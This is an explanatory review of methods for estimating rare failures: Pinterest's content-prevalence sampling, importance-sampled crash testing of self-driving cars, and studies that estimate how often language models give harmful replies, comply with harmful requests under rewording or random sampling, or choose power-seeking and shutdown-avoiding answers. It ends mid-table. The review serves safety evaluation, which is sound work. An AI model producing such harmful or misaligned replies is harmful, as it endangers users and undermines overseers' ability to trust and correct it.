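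The correction remains valid when the validation items come from a different distribution (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*), but only if the grader's errors depend solely on the true answer (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). If they do, an expert set could contain far more violations than real traffic and still give the right error rates. But borderline images are harder to grade than ordinary ones, so a set with more of them gives a higher false-positive rate.

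Fiedler also found that using one set of error rates for two different AI models could make the worse one appear better. Similarly, a platform that applied last year's error rates to both last year's and this year's content could make the worse year appear better.

The error rates also have to reflect how often people view each item. Suppose half of all views go to a few very popular items, where the false-positive rate is 0.25%, and the other half go to obscure items, where it is 0.05%. The correction should use the average over views, 0.15%. If 99% of the items are obscure, a uniform sample of items would give a rate of only about 0.05%. If the true prevalence and the share of violations caught are the same as before, using that lower rate would make the corrected prevalence about twice the true prevalence.

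Pinterest avoids both problems by sending a random subset of its daily sample to human reviewers and reweighting their results the same way it does for the main estimate. This gives the grader's error rates for the same population of views that the main estimate covers. The accuracy of the correction then depends mainly on having enough reviews and on the reviewers being right.

### Finding problems with the same sample

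Pinterest also uses the daily sample to find where violations occur. For each sampled item, the system records the content's age and how many views came from each country, from search and from the home feed. To estimate prevalence in search results, it counts only the views from search. If item C in the earlier example had received 1,500 of its 2,000 views from search, the search estimate would use 1,500. These estimates need no new labels, but they are much less precise for small groups.

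When popular content that violates policy appears in the sample on several consecutive days, experts examine it. They may discover that the policy is ambiguous, that a new kind of abuse is spreading, or that the language model keeps making the same mistake. They can then clarify the policy, change enforcement or improve the model's instructions. The daily sample and user reports also supply candidates for the expert-labeled set. Tian and colleagues favor candidates unlike the content already in the set, so the experts spend more time on unfamiliar content.

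The same labels help Pinterest test possible fixes. Xu and colleagues use them to estimate how often items in each range of risk scores belong to a content category. They then apply these rates to the views in each group of an experiment, so they can measure about 100 experiments a day without labeling more items. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labeling 92% of the time.

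This shortcut may be less reliable when the fix uses the risk score. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for two categories. Direct labeling showed that views of these categories fell by 19% and 24%, while the shortcut gave 27% and 36%. Chance may explain much of the difference. But the shortcut also assumes that items with similar scores are equally likely to belong to the category in both groups, and a filter could make that untrue.

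### What the sample can still miss

Risk weighting makes familiar violations easier to find, but it can miss new ones that the risk model scores too low. Suppose 0.02% of views go to a new kind of violation with a risk score of 0.001, while the average score across all views is 0.05. A daily sample of 50,000 items weighted only by views would include about ten of these violations. With risk weighting and a negligible floor, the sample would include about one every five days. That item would raise the day's estimated prevalence by 0.1 percentage points, five times the new violation's true share of views.

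The estimate would still be right on average over many days, but on most of those days the company would see no sign of the new violation. A larger floor would help, much as Owen's defensive mixture does. With a floor of 0.01, the sample would include almost two of these violations a day, and the number of very risky items in it would fall by only about a sixth. Dobi and colleagues instead recommend a floor below the lowest observed score, which means every item can be selected, but some may have almost no chance of it.

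Even when a new violation enters the sample, the language model may not flag it, and the human reviewers may not see it because they check only part of the sample. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI graders for customer transactions, notes that if a grader flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate from its results.

Prevalence also counts every view equally, whatever the content or the viewer. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, everyone might see some occasionally, or a few people might see it constantly. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of daily users who see at least one violation, but leave the details to future work. An extremely harmful item that only ten people see would barely affect either number and would almost never enter the sample, so Pinterest is more likely to learn about it from a user report.

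## Self-driving cars: making dangerous traffic common in simulation

Before letting a self-driving car drive among other people, its developer needs to know how often it will crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving this would take. In 2013, 1.09 people died in US road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

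It takes far less driving to measure the rate of less serious failures. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a self-driving car matches that rate. But a developer who changes the software may have to start the count again.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. A researcher argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they are 80% sure that a car's rate is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and think that if they are wrong, it is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, they should be about 97% sure of the lower rate. This saves a lot of driving, but only if they had good reason for their initial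 80% confidence.

### Altering one driver at a time

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but crashes are just as rare in realistic simulated traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used importance sampling to make crashes common. At some moments in their simulation, the drivers around the tested car are more likely to behave dangerously than real drivers would be, and the researchers weight each crash to correct for this.

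They started with a model of ordinary highway traffic based on recordings of real driving in Michigan. Once a second, each simulated vehicle either changes lanes, left or right, or applies one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. It makes each maneuver as often as real drivers did in a similar situation.

The program then calculates a score for every maneuver each nearby vehicle could make, multiplying how often real drivers make that maneuver by the chance that it would cause a crash with the tested car. Feng and colleagues call this score the maneuver's criticality. The testers cannot inspect how the tested car makes decisions, so they estimate the chance of a crash using a simple model of how such a car might drive.

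The program alters only the vehicle whose maneuvers have the highest total criticality. With probability ε, that vehicle behaves as a real driver would. Otherwise, the program picks one of the vehicle's dangerous maneuvers at random, with probability proportional to the maneuver's criticality. If no maneuver could cause a crash, the program changes nothing.

Altering so few choices keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. A run's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered choices, and nearby vehicles make about 95 choices in a 400-meter test. Suppose each altered choice multiplied the run's weight by an independent factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1. Altering all 95 choices would reduce the effective sample size to about 1/8,600 of the number of runs. Feng and colleagues altered fewer than two choices per test on average, which would keep the effective sample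 size at about 86% of the number of runs. They could alter so few because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic crashes occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

### One crash, worked through

Suppose the tested car is following another car, and ε is 0.5. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Maneuver by the car ahead | Chance in real traffic | Stand-in's chance of a crash | Chance in the test | Weight |
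|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes very hard | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.00027 |
| Brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.0080 |
| Anything else | 0.9989 | 0 | 0.499 | 2 |

The criticality of very hard braking is 0.0001 × 0.3, or 0.00003, and that of hard braking is 0.00001. When the program picks a dangerous maneuver, it therefore chooses very hard braking three-quarters of the time. The chance of very hard braking in the test is half of 0.75 plus half of the natural 0.0001, or about 0.375. This is about 3,750 times the chance in real traffic, so the maneuver gets a weight of about 1/3,750.

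Suppose a run contains two such moments. At the first, the car ahead does nothing unusual, which has a weight of 2. At the second, it brakes very hard, which has a weight of 0.00027, and the tested car hits it. The crash counts as 2 × 0.00027, or about 0.00053 of a crash. If 10,000 runs produced 300 crashes like this one, the raw crash rate would be 3%, but the estimated rate in ordinary traffic would be about 1.6 per 100,000 runs.

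### How much faster the method is

Two years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) replaced the fixed ε with a neural network that learned how often to choose a dangerous maneuver at each critical moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the network only on those moments, which let them skip more than 99% of the simulated steps.

The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

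| Experiment | Ordinary simulation | Dangerous traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, rule-based car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| 2021, highway, trained car | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
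| 2023, real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The two largest speed-ups come from tests in which a real car drove around an empty track and reacted to virtual traffic. Feng and colleagues used a simplified traffic model for these tests because they expected the more realistic one to require around 10,000 laps. A speed-up in the thousands is therefore a better guide to what the method can do in realistic traffic.

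Track tests are also few in number, and *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling may not give an accurate estimate when the number of tests is strictly limited. A small set of tests can easily miss a rare crash that has a large weight in the estimate.

Training the traffic can make this problem worse. The network was rewarded for reducing the variance of the estimate, and it can do this by avoiding crashes that would have large weights. When Feng and colleagues trained a network on data from its own choices, the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose a dangerous maneuver 1% of the time.

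### The check against ordinary simulation

To check the 2023 method, the researchers tested the same simulated car on the two-lane highway about 234 million times in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million times in dangerous traffic. The car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million tests in ordinary traffic and 3.21 of every 1,000 in dangerous traffic, so each crash in dangerous traffic had to count, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. After this weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for each type of crash.

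The ordinary tests would have produced only about 37 crashes at the reported rate, which gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus one third. The comparison therefore rules out a large error in the weights but could easily miss a bias of 20%. It is even less precise for individual crash types, some of which must have had only a handful of crashes in the ordinary tests.

The check also shows only that the dangerous traffic gives the right answer for the simulated world. Both sets of tests used the same traffic model and simulator, so the check can't show whether that answer is right for real roads.

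### A catalogue of crashes

The 3.15 million tests in dangerous traffic would have produced about 10,000 crashes, compared with 37 in a far larger number of ordinary tests. Developers can study these crashes to find out what went wrong. In one from the 2021 experiments, the tested car moved left to avoid a vehicle that was cutting in, but that vehicle moved back to the left at the same time. In another, it swerved around one vehicle and hit a second that was also cutting in.

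Developers need the weights to decide which crashes matter most. In the worked example, a crash after hard braking counts about 30 times as much as one after very hard braking. Even if the test produced ten crashes after very hard braking for every one after hard braking, the hard-braking crashes would still account for about three-quarters of the estimated crash rate.

The newest application is in two October 2026 papers by Liu, Wang and colleagues. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes a test meant both to estimate a crash rate and to find unknown failures. *Part II* applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The car drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track.

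The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The runs also revealed three faults. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its route around another vehicle. Its developers fixed this fault. It also did not slow down for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout until they were already in its path. Finally, it stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street because it did not account for the other car's red light. Autoware's manual already listed this last fault as a limitation.

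The same runs therefore produced both a rate and a list of faults. But Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, which is too often to make it a hard test of the method. About 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would be enough to estimate its crash rate to within 30%. That would take little computing, and the result could also be used to check the weighted estimate.

### Crashes that the stand-in does not expect

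The method makes a maneuver more common only if the stand-in predicts that it could cause a crash. At a critical moment, a maneuver it predicts to be harmless becomes less common than in ordinary simulation. With ε at 0.5, such a maneuver happens half as often, so it has a weight of 2.

Suppose the tested car crashes in only two ways. As the stand-in predicts, it fails to stop 1% of the time when the car ahead brakes very hard. It also has a fault that makes it crash once in every 100,000 times the car ahead brakes gently, which real drivers do at 5% of moments. In real traffic, the first problem causes one crash per million moments and the second causes half a crash per million.

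In 10,000 critical moments, the test would produce about 38 crashes of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate would look precise, but at about one per million it would be a third too low. The testers would need about 4 million such moments, on average, to see the second kind once.

Experiments with simulated cars suggest that the method can work even when the tested car differs from the stand-in. In 2021, the speed-up was larger for the trained car than for the rule-based car, although only the rule-based car used the same kind of driving model as the stand-in. In 2023, traffic trained with one car gave accurate results for another, about 1,000 times as fast as ordinary simulation. However, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that the method can lose much of its efficiency when the tested car differs from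 the stand-in, and proposes adjusting the traffic as results come in.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of real crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If so, making the other simulated drivers more dangerous may do little to reveal many of the ways these cars crash.

The researchers therefore also tested Autoware on 14 basic driving skills in fixed scenarios, and it passed six. It hit a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator used for the Autoware tests, points out that such predefined scenarios cannot give a reliable crash rate.

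Liu and colleagues also do not make fully clear how the 2026 test treats unexpected crashes. They write that the altered vehicle's behavior mixes natural and dangerous driving, but their formula omits the natural part and sets ε, which should be a probability, to 3,000. The formula may be misprinted. If the program also omitted natural driving, maneuvers that the stand-in rated harmless would never occur at critical moments, and the estimate would be biased.

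### The traffic model

Each weight also depends on how often real drivers make a maneuver. If very hard braking is twice as common as the model assumes, every crash that follows it should count twice as much, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

Dangerous maneuvers are rare in driving data as well as on the road. The 2021 model used recordings with about 14,000 lane changes, all on highways in dry, daylight conditions. By the rule of three, a kind of lane change that occurs less than about once in every 4,700 lane changes could be missing from them. The model would then assign it zero probability, so the program would never choose it.

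Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a traffic model based on driving data may not reproduce real crash rates. They therefore have their simulated drivers make mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. They adjust the frequency of each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match suggests that the adjustment worked, but it is not an independent check because the researchers had used crash statistics to tune the model. A stronger test would compare the model with crashes from a city whose data they had not used.

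A traffic model that exactly matches the crash rate of human drivers could still give the wrong crash rate for a self-driving car. Suppose two models both give the right rate for humans, but drivers in the first model run red lights twice as often and tailgate less often than drivers in the second. A self-driving car that brakes well but does not watch for people running red lights would crash much more often in the first model. People may also drive differently around a car when they can see that it has no driver.

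### What the simulator leaves out

Liu and colleagues gave the simulated Autoware the exact position of every other vehicle, so it did not have to work from camera and sensor data. The estimated crash rate therefore leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect an object or misidentifying it. Feng and colleagues noted that their 2021 simulation did not test perception either, for example in bad weather.

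Testing on a real track solves only part of this problem. When Liu and colleagues put Autoware in a real car and added virtual traffic, they again supplied the positions directly. The car crashed in various ways, as it had in simulation. In one crash, it had a green light and braked too late for a car running a red light. These results support the simulation's predictions about the kinds of crashes that occur, but the researchers did not report a crash rate from the track to compare with the simulated one.

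They did test perception in a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software, with a robotic dummy car and a dummy child on the track. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% in cases like these. Liu and colleagues describe the gap between simulation and reality, in both sensor data and people's behavior, as one of the most significant challenges for this kind of testing.

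### Crash rates from cars on the road

Driverless taxis now provide data that did not exist when Kalra and Paddock did their calculation. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock said would be needed.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
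| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

These figures still do not show whether Waymo's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, because they combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also drove these miles over years in which its software changed. And the national death rate includes motorcycles and highways, while Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on surface streets.

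Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo also has to reweight its data, adjusting the human benchmark to reflect where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The difference in overall crash rates varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. In San Francisco, the rate was 35% lower. A rate from one simulated town may therefore poorly predict the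 rate elsewhere, even if the simulation is perfect.

Liu and colleagues' estimate for Autoware cannot be checked against Waymo's crash rates, because the two cars run different software on different roads. A fair check would compare a simulated forecast for a car with its crash rate after it had driven enough miles on the roads in the forecast. Waymo has enough data to make such a check useful for injury crashes, since its cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, enough to measure the rate to within about 15%.

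Comparing the types of crash would also help check the simulation. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 169 rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 15 intersection crashes and 88 rear-end crashes. A simulation that predicted the right total for Waymo but mostly intersection crashes would be right only by accident, and engineers who relied on it would work on the wrong problem.

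Fleet data are much less useful for checking forecasts of the worst crashes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer such crashes than people do, but a count of three is consistent with any forecast from one to eight.

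## Estimating rare failures of language models

Evaluators who replay 200,000 conversations learn little about a failure that happens once in a million. Researchers who test self-driving cars make crashes common by altering the traffic around the car. Evaluators can similarly make a language model's failures more common by altering its inputs, and they can also alter the model's choice of words, which is usually partly random.

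### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

A failure can be rare because people seldom send the input that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives the bad reply even when they do. Suppose two chatbots each fail in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The first always fails in conversations about one obscure drug, which make up 1 in 100,000, and never fails otherwise. The second has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in any conversation. An evaluator who picks 1,000 conversations at random and generates 1,000 replies to each can expect ten failures from the second chatbot. The first has a 99% chance of producing none, because the sample is that likely to include no conversations about the drug.

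With m conversations and k replies to each, the variance of the estimated prevalence is:

V/m + W/(mk)

V is the variance of the failure probability p across conversations, and W is the average of p(1 − p). Extra replies to the same conversation reduce only the second term, so they don't help with the first chatbot, where W is zero. V is zero for the second chatbot, so 1,000 replies to one conversation are as informative as one reply to each of 1,000 conversations.

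### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries, see no failures, and then release it to answer millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at the larger scale. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look harmless in a single test, but it is much more likely to cause a failure than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

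Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest that an evaluator would expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The researchers assume the Gumbel shape, for which:

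log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, so higher scores are rarer. If one query in n scores above ψ(n), the left side is log(1/n), and therefore:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the last step with the wrong sign for b. To make a forecast, the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores among the test queries, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back into a probability.

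Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁹. The exponent shrinks from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. It should shrink to 6.75 for the worst of 10,000 queries and to about 5.06 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 115,000. A factor of 0.7 would change the last forecast to 1 in 26,000, and a factor of 0.8 would change it to 1 in 580,000. The forecast depends on only ten scores, so it can vary a great deal with which test queries happen to be chosen.

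The researchers use the same line to forecast the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability. They also calculate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers n queries once each, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all n queries, where p is each query's elicitation probability. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, at least one will cause a failure 63% of the time.

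### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without generating replies.

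In another experiment, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. The researchers gave each prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how likely it was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown.

The table converts the published errors into factors. A typical error of 50 means forecasts were, on average, 50 times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than fitting a line to the highest ten.

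| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error in the table covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large mattered little in practice. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they were less likely to give false reassurance.

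The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each reply contained a relevant keyword. Forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing a keyword were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, partly because the probabilities were much higher in this experiment. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a keyword in more than half of its replies.

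The formula depends on the test queries and the later queries coming from the same pool, as they did in all these experiments. If one real query in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, with the invented numbers above, the evaluator would forecast a worst case of 1 in 115,000, although about ten of the next 100,000 queries would each have a 50% chance of causing a failure.

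Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people may use a new model in new ways. Updating the forecasts with real queries after release, as they suggest, would reduce this problem. They tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a million times as many, would go far beyond their evidence.

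### Thousands of replies to the same query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the second kind of rarity, where the query stays the same. They gave five models 313 harmful queries and used no techniques to get around the models' training. The table compares one reply made of the model's most likely words with 10,000 replies drawn at random.

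| Model | Queries with a harmful single reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could come from a 1 in 7,400 chance of a harmful reply to each query, so it does not mean that the model usually complies. A perfectly safe model would also score 74% if the automated grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 7,400. But Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9% with the same grader, which a false-positive rate of 1 in 50,000 would fully explain. Most of Llama's figure therefore seems to reflect real failures, unless the grader wrongly flags Llama's replies more often than Olmo's.

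Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often each query gets a harmful reply, which takes fewer replies than sampling from the original model. They generate replies with a less safe version of the model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one.

These estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Reweighting also worked at least as well as direct sampling for flattering the user and making up facts, two kinds of misbehavior that do not involve harmful requests, but the tests used only 20 leading questions for each.

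The comparison left out queries with no harmful reply in the 10,000 brute-force samples, so it is a poor check on the rarest failures. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of being included. If it is included, its brute-force rate will be at least ten times too high, so a correct reweighted estimate will look too low. The comparison also can't detect cases where reweighting badly underestimates the rate for an excluded query.

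Similar queries can also have very different failure rates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful replies. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful rewording. An evaluator who tests only one wording may therefore attribute a failure to the model's randomness when it depends mostly on the input.

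The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst results among the rest, again with extreme-value theory, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the remaining 70% would also have had a rewording in the 30%. Predicting the results for new requests would be harder.

### Extrapolating from a version that fails often

An evaluator with two versions of a model can also measure the failure rate where failures are common and extend the trend to where they are rare. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, published in May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri tried this with a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a less safe variant. Across a series of models between the two, the logarithm of the rate of compliance with a harmful request followed a roughly straight line, provided the rate was below 50%. They fit this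 line and extended it to the original model to estimate its rate.

The 30-fold reduction in the title refers to the number of replies needed to sort requests. The researchers took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and predicted which ones would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many replies, but this does not show that the estimated rates were accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison the researchers sampled directly from the less safe variant, while Angell and colleagues had tuned their variant to give precise estimates.

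*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, from October 2026, describes a method that needs only one batch of graded replies. The method compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that made the failure rare. In the main example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to compare passwords in a way that always takes the same time. The failure is an ordinary comparison, whose timing can reveal the password.

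The two versions define a scale, α, with the fine-tuned model at −1 and the earlier one at 0. Higher values correspond to altered models that fail more often. ALE works in three steps.

1. It generates replies at several values of α, so that failures become common.
2. It measures how different these replies are from the earlier model's, which requires no grading. From this, it chooses a value, α*, where failures should be common and the logarithm of the failure rate should still follow a straight line.
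3. It grades 1,024 new replies at α*. These give both the failure rate there and the slope of the line.

A single batch can give the slope because the software knows how the probability of each reply changes with α. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failing replies. Its logarithm therefore changes at the average rate at which the logarithms of those probabilities change, and the failures in the batch are a random sample from which to estimate that average. With s as the slope, the estimate at another value β is:

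rate at β = rate at α* × exp[(β − α*) × s]

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 replies (12%) failed at an α of 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be about 3.2 per 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would more than halve that, to 1.4 per 100,000. Errors in the slope matter more the further the evaluator has to extrapolate, and any bend in the line adds another error.

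Of 41 extrapolated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. Some rates were below 1 in 10,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of replies. Direct measurement found at least five failures for each rate, so this result doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate for failures too rare to count. The tests also used only versions of Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

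### Learning which inputs cause failures

Kim and colleagues look for the rare inputs on which a model fails. They start with nine templates for grade-school math problems. A program changes the names and numbers in each template to make about 100,000 versions of it. The model answers each version several times, and the version counts as a failure if the model's most common answer is wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated. In one template about sugar and water, 86% of a model's failures occurred when the ratio included exactly one cup of water, because the model wrongly converted the cup into teaspoons. In two other examples, a single fraction or area accounted for 82% and 81% of another model's failures.

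The researchers found these patterns by testing every version of each problem. They use the cross-entropy method to find the patterns with fewer tests. They begin with random versions of the problem, and in the next round they raise the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in the versions the model failed. After ten rounds, they estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. Between a tenth and a half of the final draws come from the original distribution, as in Owen's defensive mixture.

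When one model gave 16 answers to each version of the problems from one template, the method needed 156 times fewer versions than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. With four answers per version, the reduction for the same model and template was at most about 21%, because more of the failures were random mistakes that followed no pattern. Most reductions in the study were greater than twofold, but some were close to zero.

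Even small gains in efficiency help compare models that all look nearly perfect. On one template, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% for one model and 0.061% for another. These rates are for problems with uniformly random numbers, so the models may fail more or less often on users' own questions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages to estimate the rate of failures that come in degrees, such as extremely long replies. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produced the longest replies, and search for more prompts whose replies meet the same length cutoff. They then repeat this with a higher cutoff. If two rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the final set exceed the target length, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

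Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some estimates took as few as 200 replies. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another language model. The researchers therefore say the rates are for comparing models under the same conditions, and warn against treating them as estimates of how often failures occur in real use.

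### Copying promising replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physics, to unusual outputs. The evaluator uses only the original model and pauses it partway through its replies. A program then copies unfinished replies that seem likely to become failures and drops some of the others.

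Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become failures. The program replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It keeps 50 replies from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. The model then continues all 100 replies. If five of the copies become failures and none of the other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Bad guesses about which replies will fail make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

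The measured gains were small. In one test, a small model's stories turned toxic about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version of the method shown for this prompt was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while one that relied only on a toxicity score was less than half as efficient.

Liu and colleagues report that the average of 40 runs was off by only 1% to 4% for their three best versions. These small errors must be partly luck, because individual runs varied by more than the rate itself, so even an average of 40 would typically be off by at least 25%.

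On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best version's estimates were closer to the reference rates than those of two methods that use proposal distributions. However, two of the three categories shown had rates between 2% and 4%, which are too high to call rare. In those two, the estimates varied from run to run about as much as estimates from direct sampling with the same number of replies would have. They varied much less than direct sampling only in the third category, where the rate was 0.25%.

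### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

Importance sampling can miss failures of a language model for the same reason that the self-driving tests could miss an unexpected kind of crash. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure, most batches won't include it, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. When a batch does include one, that failure's large weight can make the estimate far too high.

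The ALE paper shows this happening with real models. In its tasks, a model writes a whole function, so the code can be insecure in several ways. The table shows six of the 12 rates measured this way. Coverage is the share of directly sampled failures whose exact code also appeared among the altered model's failures. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the direct measurement, so 1 means they agree.

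| Coverage | Direct rate per 100,000 | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Reweighted ÷ direct, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
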